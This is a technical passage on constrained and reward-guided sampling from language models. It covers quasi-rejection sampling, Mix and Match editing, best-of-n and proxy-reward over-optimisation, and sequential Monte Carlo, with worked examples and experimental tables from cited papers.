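One test required every text from the small GPT-2 to contain the word "Wikileaks". Filtering GPT-2's own output gives exact samples, but only about one in 10,000 of its texts contains the word. To make the word more common, Eikema and colleagues tried a fine-tuned model and GPT-2 with one of five prompts, such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:".

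When the proposal uses a prompt, the program computes each text's proposal probability $q(x)$ with the prompt and its GPT-2 probability $b(x)$ without it. Texts that are likely only because of the prompt therefore get low weights. This matters because the prompted model will produce texts about Wikileaks, whereas many ordinary texts only mention it in passing.

Some prompts worked much better than others, and the fine-tuned model was the best proposal. It brought the output very close to the target at a higher acceptance rate than filtering GPT-2's own texts, so for this rare word it needed fewer samples even at high accuracy.

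### Biographies of scientists

A second test required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women.

| Source of texts | Average draws per output | Scientists | Women | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1.8% | 7.5% | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 69.0% | 27.3% | – |
| Quasi-rejection sampling | 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| Quasi-rejection sampling | 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% | about 0.02 |

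With ten draws per output, the texts nearly satisfy both requirements. Most of the further draws bring them closer to what the base model would have written about such people. This is visible in the KL divergence from the base model, which rose steeply as Eikema and colleagues first lowered the acceptance rate and the texts came to meet the requirements, then fell gradually as they lowered it further.

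A user who cares only about the two percentages could reach them with less computation. Of the fine-tuned model's texts, 19.6% are about women scientists and 49.4% are about men scientists. Keeping all of the texts about women scientists and 40% of those about men scientists gives the required balance, with about 2.6 draws per output. The texts would then resemble the fine-tuned model's usual output rather than the base model's.

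A user who wants high accuracy may not need the fine-tuned model. The energy here depends only on two yes-or-no features, so the largest weight is known. The share of women scientists rises from 0.14% to 50%, a factor of about 357, so exact rejection sampling from the base model needs about 357 draws per output. That is fewer than the 1,000 draws that quasi-rejection sampling used for a close approximation. This fine-tuned proposal is useful when ten draws and a moderate error are acceptable.

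### Editing a text word by word

Another family of samplers starts from a complete text and changes it in small steps. In *Mix and Match* (2022), Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick mask one word at a time and let BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words, suggest a replacement. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then decides whether to keep it. If $x'$ is the edited text and $s$ is BERT's probability of suggesting a word at that position, the acceptance probability is

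$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(x')}\, s(\text{old word})}{e^{-E(x)}\, s(\text{new word})}\right)$$

The rule favours edits that lower the energy and corrects for words that BERT suggests often. Over enough steps, the texts follow the target distribution, though no one can tell in general how many steps that takes.

Eikema and colleagues ran a similar editing sampler on the scientist biographies, starting each chain of edits from a text generated by the fine-tuned model. One step takes about as much computation as one draw in quasi-rejection sampling. The table shows results for 1,000 steps or draws per output.

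| Sampler | Women | Scientists | Perplexity | Distinct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 28.1% | 69.2% | 34.9 | 100% |
| Quasi-rejection sampling | 49.3% | 99.8% | 34.6 | 100% |
| Editing, new start for each output | 26.6% | 68.2% | 33.1 | 100% |
| Editing, one long chain | 0% | 100% | – | 0.1% |

When each output had a new starting point, a thousand edits did not change the percentages. The long chain got stuck on one biography of a man and returned it 1,000 times. A likely reason is that turning a footballer into a chemist requires several changes at once, and BERT seldom proposes "chemist" in a sentence about a football club.

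The restarted chains had slightly better perplexity than quasi-rejection sampling here and about the same on the "amazing" task, so these results don't support Eikema and colleagues' claim that editing samplers are also less fluent. The samplers differ clearly in meeting the requirements and in repetition, but those comparisons rely on single runs of the editing samplers. Perplexity can also rise as a sampler becomes more accurate. Quasi-rejection sampling scored 30.2 with ten draws per output and 34.6 with 1,000, because the target itself contains less predictable text.

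### Fluency in the Mix and Match experiments

Mireshghallah and colleagues used BERT in the energy as well, adding its fluency score to a classifier's score for the wanted property. Their energy therefore replaces the base model's probability instead of correcting it. They generated positive and negative sentences from short openings and asked people whether their sentences or PPLM's were more fluent.

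| Length in tokens | People who preferred Mix and Match | GPT-2 perplexity, Mix and Match | GPT-2 perplexity, PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71.1% | 264 | 113 |
| 20 | 62.9% | 167 | 61 |
| 50 | 46.7% | 122 | 29 |

At all three lengths, PPLM's text scored as far more fluent than Mix and Match's under GPT-2, but Mix and Match scored better under BERT. The GPT-2 score is biased towards PPLM, which uses GPT-2 to generate its text. People preferred Mix and Match at the two shorter lengths, but this preference disappeared at 50 tokens, possibly because longer texts need more edits to become coherent. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

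Using the energy function's own classifier to measure success can also overstate how often the text meets the requirement. That classifier labeled 94% to 96% of the sentences as having the requested tone, but a separate classifier did so for only 65% to 69%.

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared their method with FUDGE on controlling topic. FUDGE adjusts next-token probabilities with a classifier trained on unfinished texts. It used more topic words, scoring 1.45 against 1.21 for their method and 0.23 for unsteered GPT-2. People judged the texts edited by their method more fluent than FUDGE's in 63.5% of comparisons. Editing a 20-token text took 8 seconds, while FUDGE took 0.4 seconds.

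Another of their tasks shows how extra requirements can reduce fluency. The program rewrote story sentences so that characters acted more decisively, for example by changing "needed new shoes" to "got new shoes". Perplexity rose from 154 for the original sentences to 211 with a classifier for decisiveness in the energy, 232 with a count of decisive verbs instead, and 262 with both. Using both also changed more words per sentence, 2.5 instead of about 1.5.

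But giving the wanted property more weight doesn't always harm fluency. When the program changed the tone of restaurant reviews, its output had a perplexity of 164 with more weight on the tone classifier and 192 with more weight on keeping the original words. Trying to keep the original words seems to have left awkward sentences in place.

### Samplers that settle on the wrong distribution

Some editing samplers use gradients, which measure how the energy would change if a word's numerical representation moved slightly. These methods let the representations move freely, then convert them back to words. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) showed that three such methods don't converge to their stated target, however long they run. The paper's own samplers use gradients only to propose actual words, then apply the Metropolis–Hastings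 rule.

The effect was tested on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, with a type of food as the constraint. SVS is one of the earlier gradient methods.

| Method | Reviews about the requested food | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12% | 5.1 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 |
| Corrected sampler | 96% | 6.8 |
| Corrected sampler, one word at a time in later steps | 99% | 5.2 |

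This is the best evidence here that a faulty sampler alone can reduce fluency. SVS met the requirement at a perplexity almost three times that of the base model, while the best corrected sampler met it more often with almost no increase in perplexity. The text could therefore meet the requirement and stay fluent, and most of the fluency loss under SVS was avoidable. Variety did fall, with the share of distinct words dropping from 0.40 to 0.20, though some of this is natural when every review covers the same food.

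The test was small, with 140 texts of 20 tokens per method, and the requirement was easy to meet. The base model met it 12% of the time, so filtering its outputs would take about eight draws per accepted text, and 25 candidates would include at least one suitable review 96% of the time. Du and colleagues show that a correct editing sampler can work, but sampling whole texts is simpler for a property this common.

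### Better proposals and current practice

A better proposal reduces the number of candidates needed without changing the goal. The obvious way to get one is to prompt the model, since current models follow instructions far better than GPT-2 did. If a prompted model includes a required word nine times in ten, at least one of three candidates will include it 99.9% of the time.

The user still has to decide which model the outputs should resemble. Weights that divide by the prompted model's probability keep the original base model as the standard, as in the "Wikileaks" experiment, but they can be very uneven and so require many draws. Treating the prompted model as the base model removes these weights. The outputs then resemble what that model writes when asked, which is often what the user wanted. The choice matters more when the constraint is a balance across many outputs, because the prompt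 may change the texts in ways unrelated to that balance.

Dai and Du describe the same approach for current models with a pass-or-fail verifier. The average number of draws rejection sampling needs is then one divided by the pass rate, so a model that passes 20% of the time needs five draws on average. They also give each requirement its own $\lambda$, so one can enforce a reliable test strictly while applying a learned style or safety score gently. A gentle setting limits how far the outputs move from the base model, which limits the harm from errors in the score.

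Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as doing the sampling work in advance, so that it doesn't have to be repeated for every input. This suggests that fine-tuning suits a fixed requirement that applies to many outputs, while prompting with resampling suits one that changes from request to request. Fine-tuning and resampling also work together. For the biographies, ten draws from a fine-tuned model raised the share of scientists from 69% to 99.7%.

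## When the energy is wrong and more selection does harm

An energy is usually a stand-in for what people actually want from a text, so selecting harder for low energy can make the texts worse. This failure is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. The argument for expecting it has four steps:

1. The energy disagrees with true quality on some texts.
2. The disagreement is largest on unusual texts, which the base model rarely writes and which the energy's training data hardly covered.
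3. Drawing more candidates or steering more strongly returns more of the unusual texts whose energy is too low.
4. True quality therefore rises at first, while selection mostly removes ordinary bad texts, and then falls.

The first step is true of almost every energy in use. Unit tests have the gaps mentioned earlier, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that checkers for mathematical answers often accept only some of the valid ones. Rejecting a good text mostly wastes a candidate, so the harmful errors are those that give a bad text low energy.

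### A rare fault with the best score

Suppose the base model writes three kinds of text.

| Kind | Base probability | Energy | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 19.9% | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty | 0.1% | −2 | 0 |

The energy ranks 99.9% of the base model's output correctly. Best-of-n returns a good text when the candidates include at least one good text and no faulty one. The probability of this is $0.999^n - 0.8^n$. The next table compares it with resampling at two strengths.

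| Candidates | Good texts, best-of-n | Good texts, resampling at λ = 0.25 | Good texts, resampling at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 88% | 81% | 37% |
| 100 | 90% | 84% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 40% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 7% | 40% |

Best-of-n peaks at 97% with 24 candidates. With 10,000, nearly every set contains a faulty text, and best-of-n always picks it. Resampling at $\lambda = 0.25$ declines almost as badly, because a faulty text has $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times the weight of a good one. Resampling at $\lambda = 1$ does not decline, but most of its output is still mediocre.

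With unlimited candidates, no value of $\lambda$ gives more than 55% good texts. Best-of-24 does far better because the $n$-fold limit keeps the share of faulty texts to at most 2.4%. When faults are rare and good texts are common, a small $n$ is therefore a better safeguard than soft weights.

### When more selection does no harm

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the energies. If lower-energy texts are always better on average, adding candidates keeps improving the result, no matter how wrong the energy values are.

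With a yes-or-no check, accuracy levels off instead of falling, provided the program picks at random among the candidates that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this case. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is correct, $\tau$ the probability that the check accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate passes with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, so the probability of returning a correct answer is

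$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

The probability of returning a correct candidate never falls as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, it is 9% for one candidate, 51% for ten, and 67% in the limit. False acceptances have little effect while $nf$ is small, but they determine the upper limit when $n$ is large. If the program instead returns the accepted candidate with the highest score, errors in the score can again make the probability fall as $n$ grows.

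Experiments also show that the outcome depends on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had the small model Phi-3-Mini answer grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and took the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. Accuracy ended 5.6% below the base model's with the weakest of four reward models, and 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% above it with the other three. Accuracy may have peaked at a smaller $n$, but these gains show that selecting from thousands of candidates doesn't always make the output worse than the base model's.

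### The shape of the curve

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each text by its rank $u$, the share of the base model's texts that it beats on the proxy reward. A proxy reward is a reward that stands in for true quality. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality at rank $u$, best-of-n has an average true quality of

$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

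Their main theorem is that $Q$ has at most one turning point, so it can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking"). The hacking threshold is the peak of a rise-and-fall curve.

In their toy example, $q(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so quality rises with rank until about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero. The integral gives

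$$Q(n) \propto \frac{n}{n+12} - \frac{n}{n+13} = \frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}$$

On a scale where 1 is the highest possible quality, average quality rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

The theorem as printed covers any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose true quality is 1 for ranks from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.98 to 0.9995, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.22, 0.28, 0.20, 0.82 and 0.007 for $n$ = 1, 2, 8, 100 and 10,000, so the curve rises and falls twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. The conclusion holds if true quality rises with rank and then falls, which is the usual picture of reward hacking. The paper calls reward hacking "inevitable", which is also too strong because steady improvement is one of the four shapes.

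### Best-of-Poisson sampling

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a method that randomises the number of candidates. The program draws a number $k$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, generates $k+1$ texts and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. All $k+1$ texts have rank at most $u$ with probability

$$u\,\mathbb{E}[u^k] = u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

Differentiating gives the density of the chosen text's rank, $(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. This density is very close to that of the combined distribution that uses rank as the reward. At the same average rank, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher.

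Ordinary best-of-n also comes close to the combined distribution. Best-of-2 has an average rank of 2/3 and is about 0.02 nats further from the base model than the combined distribution with the same average rank. Best-of-Poisson has the practical advantage that $\mu$ can take any positive value, so a user can steer more gently than with best-of-2. But best-of-Poisson doesn't correct errors in the energy, and too large a $\mu$ causes the same decline as too large an $n$.

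### Choosing how hard to select

HedgeTune, the same paper's method for finding the hacking threshold, needs a sample of texts with both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from people, or from a judge too expensive to use on every candidate. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the slope of the average true quality, and searches for the setting where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the condition is

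$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

In the toy example, the solution is $n = \sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$. For resampling with $n$ fixed, the program searches over $\lambda$. It computes the covariance between rank and true quality within each set of candidates, weighting each candidate by its chance of selection. The average covariance is zero at the best $\lambda$. As long as the average is positive, higher-ranked candidates are still better on average, so stronger steering helps.

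The theorem doesn't cover resampling, so a setting where the slope is zero may not be the best one there. Even for best-of-n, a search for a zero slope could stop at the lower peak in the two-peak example. Since the labelled texts are already available, it is safer to calculate the average true quality for many values of $n$ or $\lambda$ and choose the value with the highest average. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) likewise estimates the whole curve of accuracy against $n$, in a setting where generating the answers costs more than labelling them.

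### Experiments with small proxy models

Khalaf and colleagues first created a deliberately faulty proxy reward. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small Pythia model and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. True quality rose and then fell as $n$ grew. Even with only the top 5% reversed, resampling at the best $\lambda$ beat best-of-n by about 10% with around 50 or more candidates.

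A second experiment used reward models with natural errors. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the "true" scores. The team trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM. In some runs, 25% of the labels were wrong. The team repeated each run with four random seeds.

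As $n$ grew, true quality rose and then fell in some runs. This pattern was clearer with wrong labels and with less training data. Selecting with some proxies made the answers worse from the start, so for those it was best not to select at all. In a few runs, quality fell or stayed flat and then rose at large $n$. Where quality peaked, resampling with a well-chosen $\lambda$ matched the peak and then stayed almost level as $n$ grew. The true scores also came from a learned model, so the experiment measures disagreement between two reward models, not between a reward model and people.

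### Softer weights

Other experiments confirm that softer weights can help, but only if they are soft enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and used another language model to judge quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large $n$, but it fell less with a larger $\lambda$. The paper's theory suggests that each $n$ has a best $\lambda$ when the reward is wrong. However, the theory compares upper bounds on the loss, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

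*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found that resampling with exponential weights also gave declining results in tests with up to 1,024 candidates. The same happens in the three-text example at $\lambda = 0.25$. The combined distribution already includes a KL penalty for leaving the base model, but the exponential still gives enormous weight to a rare text with an extreme score.

### Linear weights and a guarantee for any large n

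Huang and colleagues prove how an imperfect reward limits best-of-n. Let $\delta(x)$ be the error of the reward on text $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the square root of the average of $\delta(x)^2$ over the base model's texts. For any way of choosing among $n$ candidates, the n-fold limit and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_n}|\delta| = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{P_n}{b}\,|\delta|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_b\left[\left(\frac{P_n}{b}\right)^2\right]\varepsilon^2} \le \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

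If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error on the chosen texts can be up to 0.1 with 100 candidates. With 10,000, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss from best-of-n grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. Even at the best $n$, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001.

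Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one, which gives the linear multiplier described earlier:

$$\frac{p(x)}{b(x)} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-E(x) - \nu}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The program estimates $\nu$ from the candidates and then uses rejection sampling. Let $C$ measure how rare the wanted texts are. If the goal is the base model's own distribution restricted to good texts, $C$ is one divided by their share, or about 5 in the three-text example. The loss is then at most a constant times

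$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and no method can guarantee a loss of a smaller order. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound no longer depends on $n$ once $n$ is somewhat larger than $1/\beta$, so extra candidates can't weaken the guarantee. Choosing this $\beta$ is difficult because $\varepsilon$ and $C$ are usually unknown.

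In the three-text example, the linear rule with $\beta = 0.2$ gives 98.5% good texts and 1.5% faulty ones, while exponential weights give at most 55% good texts. The linear rule gives the faulty text only about three times the multiplier of a good one. It still selects too hard at $\beta = 0.01$, where 20% of the texts are faulty.

The linear rule's advantage is smaller in experiments. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, it kept accuracy at about the base model's level, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the two strongest reward models, the differences across three benchmarks were mostly within the margin of error. The comparison also used the best $\beta$ for the linear rule but not the best $n$ for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks favour best-of-n because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen $n$ is nearly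 optimal in that case.

### Adapting the rule to the prompt

Hsu and colleagues found that the linear rule often stops improving early. Their method chooses between linear and exponential weights for each prompt. For a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the weight is

$$\left(1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The weight is linear in $r/\lambda$ at $\alpha = 2$ and approaches the exponential as $\alpha$ approaches 1. When $r/\lambda = 4$, the weight is 5 at $\alpha = 2$, 9 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 54.6 in the exponential limit. The program measures how closely the best scores cluster near the maximum. It uses nearly linear weights if many texts score near the top, because exponential weights would add distortion for little gain, and switches to nearly exponential weights if high scores are rare and harder to find.

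In tests with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, this rule reached higher accuracy than the linear one, and its accuracy didn't later decline as it did with best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. A deeper problem is that a rare high score may belong to an excellent text or a faulty one, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Penalising unusual texts

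Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the reward model's internal features as well as its scores. They train a small network to predict these features on typical answers. The network's prediction error is large on unfamiliar answers, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing the best candidate.

Their tests with Llama-3.2-3B provide evidence that errors are concentrated on unusual texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

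| Benchmark | Reward alone, at its peak | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, using the reward model with the penalty gave worse results than using the penalty alone. The penalty's training data consisted only of GSM8K answers.

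For example, a long, step-by-step answer to a laundry problem used the wrong person's total and got 50 instead of 100, yet it scored near the top of 1,000 answers. The penalty moved it close to the bottom. That answer also ignored the required format, so part of the penalty's benefit may come from favouring correctly formatted answers, which a simple format check could also do.

### Combining several energies

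A program can also score each text with several energies and use the average or the worst score. In the three-text example, suppose a second energy assigns the faulty text a score of 2 and gives the other texts the same scores as the first energy. The faulty text's average is then 0, the same as a good text's. Using the worse score instead ranks the faulty text last.

This works only if the energies have different errors. Reward models trained on similar data may share a bias toward long answers, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues conclude that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Every extra energy also increases the compute needed to score each candidate.

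## Reweighting unfinished texts

A program that resamples only finished texts must finish every bad candidate before discarding it, and it selects less effectively as texts get longer. Sequential Monte Carlo addresses both problems by resampling candidates while the model is still writing them.

### Why selection weakens with length

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a simplified model in which tokens are independent and a text's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. If each token has a 50% chance of being good and the reward is the share of good tokens, most long texts have a reward close to 50%, like the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses, so the candidates' rewards hardly differ.

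| Length in tokens | Average share of good tokens, best of 25 | Average draws to find a text with at least 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 60% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 53% | about 7 billion |

The paper's proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that a text of $m$ tokens has at most an $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ chance of beating the average reward by $\varepsilon$ or more. Finding such a text therefore takes at least about $e^{2m\varepsilon^2}$ candidates, a number that grows exponentially with the text's length.

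Selecting each token separately avoids this growth. If the program draws every token twice and keeps the better one, 75% of the tokens are good, however long the text is. But it has to compute a reward for every token it draws. The method also works only because each token's contribution is known immediately and doesn't affect later tokens. According to the paper, real text doesn't fit these assumptions.

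Soft weights have the same problem. Raising the share of good tokens from 50% to 60% requires a weight of 1.5 for each good token and 1 for each bad one. The resulting target is 0.020 nats per token from the base model. By the $e^L$ rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, this takes about 7 candidates for 100 tokens and 560 million for 1,000. The paper's bound for this case mistakenly raises $\mathrm{CV}^2$ to the power $m$, when the quantity that multiplies across tokens is $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$. For gentle steering, the printed bound would imply that longer texts need fewer candidates. The paper is still correct that the number of candidates needed grows exponentially.

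### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Xefteri and colleagues set out the algorithm in their work on grammatical structure. In its general form, it has five steps:

1. Start $n$ empty texts with equal weights.
2. Extend each unfinished text by a token, or by a block of tokens, drawn from the proposal.
3. Update each text's weight.
4. If the effective sample size has fallen below a chosen fraction of $n$, draw $n$ texts from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Give each of them the average of the old weights.
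5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every text is finished, then return one with probability proportional to its weight.

For a new token $x_t$ from the proposal $q$, the update in step 3 is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \cdot \frac{b(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{F(x_{\le t})}{F(x_{<t})}$$

Here $F$ estimates $V$, the average of $e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$ over the ways the base model might finish the text. $V$ also appears in the exact next-token formula. For a finished text, $F$ equals $e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$.

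Multiplying the updates along a text cancels the intermediate forecasts. If the program never resamples in step 4, the final weights are therefore the usual importance weights, and the procedure is the same as resampling finished texts. A poor forecast wastes candidates, but the output still approaches the same distribution as $n$ grows, provided that $F$ is nonzero for every beginning that could still lead to a permitted text.

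Suppose a text has four sentences, and each independently has a 10% chance of meeting some requirement. All four meet it in only 1 text in 10,000, so a set of 100 finished candidates has about a 1% chance of containing a success. Sequential Monte Carlo with 100 candidates checks them after the first sentence, keeps the ten or so that meet the requirement, copies them to get back to 100, and repeats this for each later sentence. The chance that all 100 fail at a given sentence is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, so the procedure succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Both methods generate 400 sentences.

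### Why the weights need a forecast

In this example, every failure is visible immediately. A requirement that depends on the ending is harder, because a score for the text so far can favour the wrong candidates.

Suppose 10% of solutions to a mathematics problem begin with a careful setup and 90% with a quick guess. The careful solutions are correct 80% of the time and the guesses 10% of the time, so 17% of all solutions are correct. A checker that rewards visible progress gives the guesses a score of 1 and the unfinished careful solutions a score of 0.5. Resampling in proportion to this score cuts the share of careful solutions to 5%, and only 14% of the finished solutions are then correct. Resampling in proportion to the true chance of success raises the share of careful solutions to 47%, and 43% of the finished solutions are correct.

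Deng and colleagues made an early forecast of this kind in 2020, when they sampled endings to estimate next-token probabilities. Sequential Monte Carlo needs forecasts only for its $n$ unfinished texts, far fewer than one for every possible next token.

A program can also train a network to make the forecast. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* describes several training methods. One fits the network to the final scores of sampled texts. Another requires each forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one step later, a property the exact value $V$ always has.

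The same paper uses this property to measure the forecast's error. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and suppose the forecast and the average one step later never differ by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. In the worst case, any sampler that uses this forecast needs at least $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ operations, up to a constant factor. For 300 steps, this bound is about 7 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but about 190 million if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Longer texts therefore need more accurate forecasts at every step.

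If the error is proportional to $1/T$ or smaller, sequential Monte Carlo avoids exponential growth. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can change the forecast, and let $\delta$ be the permitted total variation distance from the target. The paper proves that the following number of candidates is enough:

$$n \ge \frac{L^6\, T\, (1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

With $L = 2$, $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 12 million candidates, whereas experiments typically use 10 or 20. The theorem shows how the number of candidates grows, but it doesn't help in choosing $n$. It also excludes hard constraints, because a single forbidden token can reduce the forecast to zero, in which case no finite $L$ exists.

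### Reasoning and code

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It tested three models with seven billion parameters on mathematics, programming and science questions, without training the models themselves. The program kept 16 candidates and extended them by 64 tokens at a time for code and 512 for the other tasks. The reward for code came from running unit tests and checking syntax, and the reward for the other tasks came from networks that score partial reasoning.

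The program weighted each candidate by its reward so far and resampled when the effective sample size was low. It then tried to repair low-reward duplicates by writing a new last block. To decide whether to accept the new block, it sampled two continuations of each version and compared their estimated future value. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent correct:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
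|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, temperature 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| One sample, temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Best-of-n by the model's own log-probability | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, reward so far only | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with repairs and sampled continuations | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

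The fairest comparison is between the two versions of sequential Monte Carlo, which used the same rewards. The version with repairs was better in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 to 15.3 percentage points. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the sampled continuations from that of replacing duplicates, because the simpler version had neither.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also compared the methods by the number of tokens generated, on 82 of the programming problems. Best-of-n and the simpler version reached about 73% and didn't improve beyond 16 candidates. The full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem. Generating more tokens therefore doesn't explain the full method's lead over the simpler version.

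These results don't show that the method beats whole-text selection with the same reward, because the best-of-n program ranked answers by the base model's log-probability and never used the unit tests. Best-of-n selection with those tests could be a strong baseline. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 16 independent attempts include a correct solution 81% of the time, and a reliable test would identify it. If the reward used the same tests that graded the final answers, the programming scores also overstate how well the method works on problems without known tests.

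The full method also does not sample exactly from any single target distribution, because its weighting stage targets the locally cooled model times the reward, while its repairs target the whole-text sharpened model times the reward. This matters little for finding correct answers, but more for a user who wants the outputs to follow a particular distribution.

### Combining several language models

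*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the algorithm to combine two models, or one model with two prompts. One way is to multiply the two probabilities of a whole text and take the square root. This gives a combined distribution with the first model $b_1$ as the base model and $\frac{1}{2}\ln(b_1(x)/b_2(x))$ as the energy, where $b_2$ is the second model. The program makes its forecast by combining the two models' probabilities for the text so far.

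A small experiment shows the difference between combining probabilities over whole texts and combining them token by token. The team gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions by how well they fitted both. Multiplying token probabilities and rescaling at each position gave too much weight to vague completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". These token-by-token scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the model's probabilities after a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, compared with 0.96 for the whole-text scores.

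In the main experiments, ten candidates were often enough to improve on the better of two prompts. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with the combined distribution that worked best overall, which used the lower of the two probabilities for each text.

| Task | Better single prompt | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| Writing database queries | 36.9% | 42.4% |
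| Writing valid JSON | 86.1% | 89.7% |

The gains weren't universal. Combining prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 84.8% to 79.1%, and it did not help on multiple-choice questions.

Chan and colleagues then switched off step 4, so the program weighted the finished texts without resampling unfinished ones. Accuracy hardly changed. On word sorting with Llama, it was 43.0% without this resampling and 43.2% with it, and across nine combinations of model and task, the averages for different resampling settings differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. With ten candidates, nearly all the benefit over token-by-token combination therefore came from correct importance weights on whole texts. Resampling midway may matter more for longer outputs or harder targets.

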